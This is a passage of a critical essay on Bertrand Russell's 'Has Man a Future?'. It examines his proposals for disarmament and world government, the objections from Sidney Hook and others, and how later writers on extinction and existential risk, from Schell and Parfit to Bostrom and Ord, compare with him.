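In chapter 9, Russell proposes that disarmament start with an end to tests, followed by a halt to the spread of nuclear weapons and then an inspected end to their manufacture. Inspectors could not hope to find bombs that a government had already hidden. Russell would have them look for the means of delivery instead, because fixed launching sites are easy to detect and submarines are hard to build in secret. This was a good idea, and the superpowers did much the same when they first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. They counted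 silos and submarine launch tubes and used satellites to check.

Governments partly adopted some of the other steps he proposed. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests still allowed underground tests, so it reduced fall-out but let the arms race continue. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit and from the moon. Russell had warned of satellites dropping bombs on the countries below, and had imagined Russian commissars and American marines travelling to the moon to exterminate each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also committed nuclear-armed states to negotiate on disarmament. None of these treaties gave weapons to an international body.

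### Where arms control stands in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, and that no negotiations have begun. In May the review conference of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in deadlock over Iran. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) reports that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each failed over a single regional issue.

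The great powers have since made a declaration much like the one Russell wanted. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes how five nuclear powers affirmed this sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States affirmed it again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable, and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. The superpowers made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals after 1985, so such a declaration can accompany progress, but the later ones show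 that governments can sign it without changing course.

Russell's rule that neither side should gain is also hard to apply to arsenals of very different sizes. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own.

The three presidents were much further from Russell on international law. The text published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) stresses the consent of states and the immunity of their officials, and says that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. That court, which began work in 2002, is the closest yet to the court Russell wanted for leaders whose own countries would not punish them.

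### The objections Russell answered

Russell thought nationalism was the strongest source of opposition to world government. He imagined a patriotic Briton learning that the world would have only one navy and that a Russian would sometimes command it. Russell replied that the case for unlimited national freedom would equally justify unlimited personal freedom. Laws against murder make people freer on the whole, and an enforceable law against war would do the same for nations. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every limit on sovereignty is slavery, but it does not address the concern of someone who would accept the limit and still distrust whoever enforced it.

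Communists feared that a world government would freeze the existing division between communist and capitalist countries. Russell says that each nation could be free to choose its own economic system, but admits that it might be very hard to secure this freedom. His constitution adds to the difficulty because it places Hungary in the same federation as the Soviet Union, and the authority would stay out of relations within a federation unless there was a risk of war or someone broke the constitution. If Hungarians had risen against Soviet rule under this system, as they did in 1956, the authority might well have had to support Moscow.

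Russell also concedes that a world government would have no foreign enemy to keep its citizens loyal. He compares people to unruly children who obey a grown-up as soon as a thunderstorm or a fierce dog frightens them. He thinks schools would have to remind everyone of poverty, malnutrition and epidemics, and of the war that might return if loyalty failed. For young people who would miss the adventure of war, he suggests expeditions to the Himalayas and space travel at public expense. He gives no evidence that these measures would hold a world state together, and rests his hopes on the belief that nine-tenths of human nature comes from upbringing.

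### Could the authority become a tyranny?

Most readers' main objection is that an authority with irresistible force could enslave the world. Russell treats this as a fear of military coups, and answers that every state faces the same danger and that the leading ones have kept their soldiers under control. He cites Abraham Lincoln, who gave a command to Joseph Hooker, a general suspected of wanting a dictatorship, and told him to win victories first. Hooker lost the battle of Chancellorsville a few months later, so the example doesn't show what he would have done after a victory. Russell also notes that Stalin easily had his generals executed. This shows that a civilian ruler can control an army, but people who fear a world tyranny fear a ruler like Stalin at least as much as they fear his generals.

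Trainer (2005), in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short*, points out that Russell was far more suspicious of power at home. In *Power* (1938) he had warned that officials with limited duties tend to become undesirably independent if nobody checks them, and that this was "especially true of the police". Trainer asks why this would not be equally true of an international police force, and suggests Russell would have replied that he wanted a government formed by consent, with powers only over war. But in *Has Man a Future?* the authority also owns raw materials and can forbid nationalist teaching, and Russell accepts that the transition might require "some limitation of freedom".

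A world tyranny would also be much harder to remove than a national one. Other countries can shelter refugees from a national despot, broadcast what he censors, arm his opponents or defeat him in war, as the Allies defeated Hitler. There would be no other countries to do this under a world despot, and the monopoly of weapons meant to prevent war would also prevent a successful rebellion.

Russell answered in an earlier essay, which Trainer quotes, that since people had progressed in 5,000 years from the despotism of the Pharaohs to the American Constitution, they might in the next 5,000 progress from a bad international government to a good one. But that earlier progress took place in a world of many states. The American colonists, for example, won their independence with help from France, Britain's rival. Despotisms can also decay from within, as the Soviet one did in the 1980s, but it was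 competing with richer countries, and its citizens could see the difference. Russell can reasonably argue that even a bad world government would be better than extinction, but he has not shown that it would improve.

### Why states grow

In chapter 7 Russell also argues that technology is pushing the world towards a single government. He says the size of a state depends on the balance between the government's love of power and the people's love of independence. Faster travel and more expensive weapons strengthen the central government by reducing the advantage that local rebels have when weapons are cheap and travel is slow.

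Russell illustrates this with examples from ancient history onwards. The Persian road from Sardis to Susa was about 1,500 miles long. A messenger on horseback could cover it in a month, but an army with baggage took three, so the Greeks of Ionia had time to prepare when they rebelled. Gunpowder later allowed kings to break their barons' castles and govern states the size of France and Spain from the centre. Russell thinks that with aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons, one government could enforce its will anywhere on earth, and soon perhaps on the moon and the planets.

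The theory is plausible for the periods he discusses, but the record since 1945 counts against it. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and 104 at the end of 1961, and it has 193 now. European empires broke up as weapons became faster and more destructive, and the Soviet Union, with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, split into fifteen states in 1991. Russell could reply that technology only limits how large a stable state can be. In that case, technology makes a world government possible but does not push anyone towards it.

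Nuclear weapons also differ from artillery in that a small state with a few nuclear missiles can threaten the largest, whereas a king with cannon could destroy a baron's castle without losing his own capital. Russell gives the immense cost of nuclear weapons as one reason states will grow. But elsewhere he expects a great many countries to acquire them, which they could hardly do if only giant states could afford them.

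### The missing middle

Russell's biographer Alan Ryan, whom Lippincott quotes, objected that an earlier version of the argument does not explain how people in a war of all against all can escape it, or show that they would do more than "exchange the frying pan for the fire". Between the wars, Russell's answer to the first objection was that one dominant country would probably create the world government. By 1961 he had ruled that out because both sides had the H-bomb, which left agreement as the only route.

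Russell's first steps do not lead to a world authority. They are acceptable because they preserve the balance of power, which a world authority would abolish. Russell partly sees this problem when he says the United Nations cannot become a world government while the great powers have a veto. He thinks they will not give up the veto until they have disarmed. But by his own account, disarmed states without a world government would still be in danger, because any major war would lead them to make bombs again.

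When Arblaster complained in *Tribune* that the book was narrow, Russell refused to wait for "vast schemes of social reform" in his reply about the lighted matches, which BRACERS quotes. That is a good defence of a test ban or a truce over Berlin, but a poor one of chapters 6 and 11, where a world constitution, common ownership of oil and an equal standard of living are themselves vast schemes. He would probably have said that only a world authority could end the danger for good. But then he needed a long-term plan as well as emergency measures, and could not dismiss a critic for asking about the plan.

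### Rival remedies

Many strategists think that armed states can keep the peace without a government above them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that a state will not attack an opponent if it might fail to destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons. He concluded that a small arsenal is enough to deter a state with a large one, and that the slow spread of such arsenals may even make war less likely. Two years earlier he had written that the prospect of a world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", because states would fight for control of it. But the threat of retaliation does not deter someone who believes they are already under attack, so false alarms would remain a danger.

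Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, agreed with Russell that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would remain, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that disarmed powers would keep plans to rebuild their bombs within weeks or months. In any crisis, each would be tempted to start rebuilding first and to strike before the others were ready. It might then be safer for states to keep a few well-protected weapons than to have none. Russell could answer that this is why disarmament needs a world authority. But states would still have to go through the dangerous period Schelling describes, unless they disarmed and set up the authority at the same time.

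Other scholars have taken world government more seriously. The historian Campbell Craig showed in *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003) that Hans Morgenthau, a leading American realist who saw states as selfish, came to believe that the threat of thermonuclear war made a world state necessary. Russell's conclusion was therefore not simply the product of idealism.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees with Russell in *Bounding Power* (2007) that anarchy is unsafe once states can destroy one another, but he thinks a world state with a monopoly of force would be unsafe too. He favours a system of mutual restraints in which neither the states nor the centre can easily use force alone. His historical model is the United States before 1861, when the states kept their own militias and the federal army was small. Deudney takes the danger of tyranny more seriously than Russell did, but the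 American union he uses as a model ended in civil war.

The modern argument closest to Russell's is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can do little to prevent crimes, the world can do little to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

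Russell and Bostrom both argue that nobody can rely on the knowledge staying unused, and that the political order must adapt to the weapons. But Russell thought the fatal invention had already arrived, while Bostrom leaves open whether it ever will. Bostrom also sets his threshold far below extinction, so he avoids Russell's habit of treating any nuclear war as the end of mankind.

Russell and Bostrom differ most over who might cause the disaster. Russell's authority would watch governments and leave ordinary policing to them, which made sense when only a state could build an H-bomb. Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion from everyday materials, so that any angry individual could destroy a city. A monopoly on armies would be useless against that danger. As a thought experiment, he describes a system that would work, in which everyone wears a device with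 cameras and microphones and AI software looks for signs of a forbidden weapon. He does not recommend building such a system now, and warns that it could serve a despot. If a future weapon made it necessary, the authority would need far more control over people's lives than Russell proposed, and its subjects would have even less chance of overthrowing it.

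## Survival or liberty: the book's critics and later writers on extinction

Someone who fears that a world authority would become a tyranny might still prefer it to a nuclear war. The choice depends on how bad human extinction would be, and on whether anything else could be as bad. Russell discusses this in chapters 1, 4 and 11, partly in reply to anti-Communists who said they would rather see the world destroyed than Communist.

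### "Liberty or death"

The slogan "Give me liberty, or give me death" comes from Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, and Russell thinks Henry was right to use it. The colonists had a just cause, they could not win without losing lives, and Henry's death might have helped them. Russell holds that dying for a good cause is noble only if it promotes the cause. A nuclear war could not produce the ordered liberty that Henry wanted, so those who would fight one in its name show "merely fanaticism".

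Russell's main argument is that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Even if Communism is as bad as its worst enemies believe, later generations might improve it, whereas nobody could improve a world of corpses. He points out that people have eventually "reformed or swept away" every dreadful tyranny in history. He makes the same argument to any Communist who would rather see mankind end than capitalism win.

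Russell also argues that a country willing to risk its own destruction has no right to risk anyone else's. Many people in India and Africa wanted no part in the quarrel, and he asks how a war that killed them without their consent could defend democracy. This is the best argument in chapter 4, because it holds even if many people would survive and even if some tyrannies last for ever. Research on nuclear winter has strengthened it, since most of those who starved would be in countries that had stayed out of the war. A supporter of the war could reply that a Communist victory might also be forced on India without its consent, but Indians would at least be alive to oppose a government they hated.

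Yet Russell does not adopt the opposite slogan, "Better Red than dead", which he attributes to West German friends of peace. In chapter 8 he imagines a Russian version, "Better capitalists than corpses", and says there is no need to decide whether either is valid, because no Western government would act on the first and no Eastern government on the second. He wants the two sides to negotiate an agreement that leaves the balance of power as it is.

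This is sensible advice to diplomats, but it does not answer the question. If Communist rule and extinction were the only choices, Russell's argument in chapter 4 would commit him to "Better Red than dead". He had accepted this in early 1958, when he told the American columnist Joseph Alsop that if the Communists would not agree to controlled disarmament, he favoured disarming unilaterally, even if that meant Communist domination.

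### Why mankind is worth saving

Russell does not take it for granted that mankind deserves to survive. In his 1945 speech to the House of Lords, he remarked that the planet would perhaps be happier without people. In chapter 1, he imagines the last man standing before Osiris, who judges the dead. The man must explain why the end of his species is a pity. He cannot plead that human life has been happy, because Russell thinks most people have lived in hardship since the invention of agriculture. Russell also doesn't think numbers count for much. Ants far outnumber people, and he had seen parts of Australia with endless termites and no people, but nobody considers termites superior to people.

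Russell's own plea to Osiris rests on knowledge, art and love. He argues that people have discovered most of what they know in the last twelve generations, that poets, composers and painters have shown what human beings can imagine, and that love between a man and a woman gives some idea of how people might one day treat everyone. He admits that few people have yet lived up to this, and asks only for "a respite" in which more of them might.

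In chapter 11, Russell answers a pessimist who would welcome a peaceful planet with no one on it. He grants that history might tempt anyone to think this, but says the pessimist knows only half the truth. He argues that poverty, illness and loneliness could become rare, and the genius of a few could become common, in the "thousands of centuries that lie before us", and that listening to the pessimist would betray that future.

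The prospect of a long future is not enough to answer the pessimist, because thousands of centuries could contain much more suffering as well as more joy. Russell also needs the future to be better than the past, which he calls probable, but he offers little evidence beyond the growth of knowledge and his faith in education. He could have given a safer answer by reusing his argument about tyranny, that people who survive can still try to improve a bad life, while extinction is permanent.

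### Sidney Hook's reply

Russell's most persistent opponent on these questions was Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become a firm anti-Communist. Hook attacked Russell's position in the magazine *The New Leader* in April 1958, in an article that the Russell Archives' BRACERS record (2004) lists as "Foreign Policy for Survival". In July the magazine printed another exchange, which the Archives' record lists as Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

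Hook reviewed *Has Man a Future?* in the *New York Times Book Review* on 14 January 1962. Six days later Russell wrote to his American publisher, Lincoln Schuster, that he did not think Hook "worth answering", because their long controversies had on the whole seemed futile. According to the Russell Archives' summary of the letter (2015), he hoped the book would go on selling "in spite of Mr. Hook". Newman (1962) reviewed the book together with Fromm's *May Man Prevail?* in *Scientific American*, under the title *Lord Russell and Erich Fromm reflect on the probability of human survival*. The philosopher David Gauthier also reviewed it that year in the journal *Dialogue*, together with a collection of essays on nuclear weapons and Christian conscience.

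Hook also set out his case in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. He thought nuclear war and surrender were not the only options, since the balance of terror had so far prevented both and might last until the two sides agreed on controlled disarmament. He argued that the Communists expected to win without a war and would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory, so the danger lay in Western weakness. If the West disarmed alone, the Soviet Union would have no reason to compromise. Even a Communist world might not be peaceful, because China might fight Russia once China had nuclear weapons, and the West could end up, in Hook's words, "both Red and Dead". The fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border in 1969 showed that this was not far-fetched.

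Hook thought the cold war was about the freedom to say no to tyranny, and that Russell was an example of that freedom. England had given Russell, its severest critic, the Order of Merit, and Hook said its treatment of him was "gentle, almost deferential" even when he incited people to break the law. By contrast, no Soviet writer had dared to defend Boris Pasternak in public. Hook admitted that the West had many injustices, but thought people could correct them as long as they could vote governments out.

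In chapter 4 Russell spends several pages on Western hypocrisy. He cites British friendship with Portugal while it was crushing a revolt in Angola, support for Franco's Spain, the Suez expedition, and the American congressional committees that jailed people for refusing to name their friends. Hook had a good answer to such lists. If a nuclear war would destroy mankind, even a perfectly free West should not fight one, so the West's faults are irrelevant. Russell's examples show that some people who talked about liberty were insincere, but the examples add nothing to his case against war.

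Hook was less fair about what his opponents valued. He called it "a monstrous doctrine" that right and wrong mean nothing unless somebody survives, and compared it to excusing any brutality in the rush for the lifeboats. Russell did not hold this doctrine, since he thought it unjust to kill neutrals, whoever survived. Hook also wrote that if fear of nuclear war justified giving in to Moscow, those who had died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight. Russell had an answer in chapter 2, where he says that a Nazi victory would have been an appalling disaster. By the test he applied to Patrick Henry, the deaths of those who resisted had helped their cause.

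Hook thought that deaths in a war against the Soviet Union could help too, since he considered it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that such a war would end all life and civilization. He and Russell therefore disagreed partly about facts. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1962) noticed this in the same symposium, writing that people who say "better dead than red" privately expect civilization to survive, while those who say the reverse privately expect that slavery will not be so bad. She rejected both slogans. The first, she thought, went back to an ancient belief that slaves are not human, and those who repeated it forgot that risking one's own life for posterity differs greatly from risking the species. *To the Summit-Reluctantly*, a 1958 editorial in the journal *Worldview*, had already noted that Arendt and Russell agreed on this.

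The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued for resistance without assuming that mankind would survive. In *The Future of Mankind*, published in English in 1961, he argued that the bomb threatened life itself and that totalitarian rule threatened a life worth living. He refused to rule out risking extinction to prevent totalitarian rule. Only someone who takes this view has to answer Russell's claim that tyrannies end.

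### Threats and tyrannies

Russell judges whether a sacrifice is noble by whether fighting would promote the cause. But threatening a nuclear war might protect liberty even if fighting one would destroy it. He comes close to this problem when he discusses West Berlin in chapter 10. If the Russians thought the Western threat was a bluff, it gave the city no protection, and if they thought so and were wrong, "the human race perishes". He says little about the remaining possibility, that the Russians might believe the threat and leave the city alone. That is roughly what happened, and West Berlin kept its freedom until Germany reunited in 1990. Hook was right that readiness to fight could preserve both peace and liberty, but he was far too sure that it always would.

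Hook's strongest argument was about what would follow a surrender. Some unilateralists hoped that people could keep resisting after a Communist conquest, as underground movements had resisted Hitler. Hook replied that those movements could rely on countries that were still free or still fighting. A Communist government with a nuclear monopoly could order a district to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. The argument for disarming would then become an argument for the fighters to surrender, since they would die anyway and surrendering would save the women and children.

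This is a serious problem for Russell, because his world authority would have the same monopoly. The record of past tyrannies offers some reassurance about a Soviet empire with rivals, but very little about a world government that became tyrannical.

Hook's fears are not very consistent with each other. If Russia and China were likely to fight after a Communist victory, neither would have a monopoly of nuclear weapons, and resistance movements might find an ally. If one government had a monopoly, there would be no nuclear war to destroy the West. Either outcome would be bad, but Hook cannot count the full harm of both.

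To settle their disagreement, the two men would have had to compare the chance of extinction with the chance of a permanent tyranny. Suppose that resisting Communism carried a 10% chance of nuclear war over several decades, and that such a war had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Resistance would then carry a 1% chance of extinction. If a permanent world tyranny were as bad as extinction, surrender would be safer for mankind's long-term future only if it carried less than a 1% chance of such a tyranny. This rough calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of people who would die in a nuclear war that humanity survived, which is reason enough to work hard to prevent one. But Russell cannot win the argument just by pointing out that extinction is permanent, because he also needs the chance of a permanent tyranny to be very small.

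### Russell and later writers on extinction

Writers had imagined the end of mankind long before Russell. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a historical survey by Beard and Torres (2024), traces stories about "the last man" back to an 1805 French novel of that name by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville. Mary Shelley used the same title in 1826, and H. G. Wells published an essay called "The Extinction of Man" in the 1890s. Russell's scene with Osiris belongs to this tradition. But until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running down of the universe. Extinction had only recently become a practical question when Russell wrote, and he connected it with politics, the long future that people stood to lose, and worse weapons to come.

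Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) is the later book most like Russell's. Schell, an American journalist, called extinction a "second death" because it would kill the living and also prevent all later generations from being born. He was more careful than Russell about the evidence, accepting that nobody could know whether a nuclear war would end the species. He argued that the possibility was enough, since nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's future. Russell could have made the same argument instead of treating extinction as certain. Schell also concluded that the system of sovereign states had to end, but unlike Russell he did not try to design a replacement.

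At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse it would be for a nuclear war to kill everyone than to kill 99% of people, a question Russell never quite asked. Most people think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization was only a few thousand years old.

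Some of Russell's remarks count against Parfit's view and others support it. In chapter 9 he writes that if killing one man is wicked, killing two hundred million is two hundred million times as wicked. By that rule, with three billion people alive in 1961, the first war would kill 2.97 billion and the second 30 million more, so the step from peace to the first war would be 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. But his answer to the pessimist, which depends on the achievements of thousands of future centuries, supports Parfit. The 1955 Manifesto is even closer to Parfit's view. It calls the destruction of London, New York and Moscow one of the "minor disasters", since the world might recover in a few centuries, and contrasts it with the end of the human race.

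Russell distinguishes collapse from extinction in chapter 6 but makes little use of the distinction. He imagines survivors who have lost all their knowledge, repeat the last hundred thousand years of history and then destroy themselves again, and says that this does not afford "much comfort". Yet in the same chapter he sees no physical reason why human life should not last for many millions of years. If it lasted ten million, a delay of a hundred thousand years would take up 1% of that time, whereas extinction would mean losing the whole future. Collapse is nearly as bad as extinction only if the survivors never recover or keep making the same mistake. Russell feared the second outcome but does not say how likely it is.

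In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom defined existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a repressive world government that lasted forever, but not a collapse from which people recovered, however many it killed. Bostrom's definition therefore puts the tyranny that Hook and Jaspers feared in the same class as the extinction that Russell feared, and Russell can exclude tyranny only by assuming that it would end.

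Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, uses a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He gives nuclear war about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and all dangers together about one in six, mostly from engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Russell also expected scientists to find something worse than the H-bomb, and mentioned germ warfare as one possibility, but he did not estimate the risk of extinction from any cause. Ord's figure for nuclear war is far below Russell's near-certainty. The two are closest in how they picture mankind. Russell calls the species an infant that has made a creditable beginning, while Ord compares it to an adolescent with dangerous new powers and most of its life ahead.

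Later writers need not have taken these ideas from *Has Man a Future?* Many were also in the Manifesto, which was much better known, and some were in Wells. Beard and Torres quote the Manifesto in their account of how scientists began to warn about nuclear weapons, but do not mention the book there. Parfit's influence is easier to establish. Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison of the two wars in a 2013 paper on existential risk, and Ord was one of Parfit's doctoral students.
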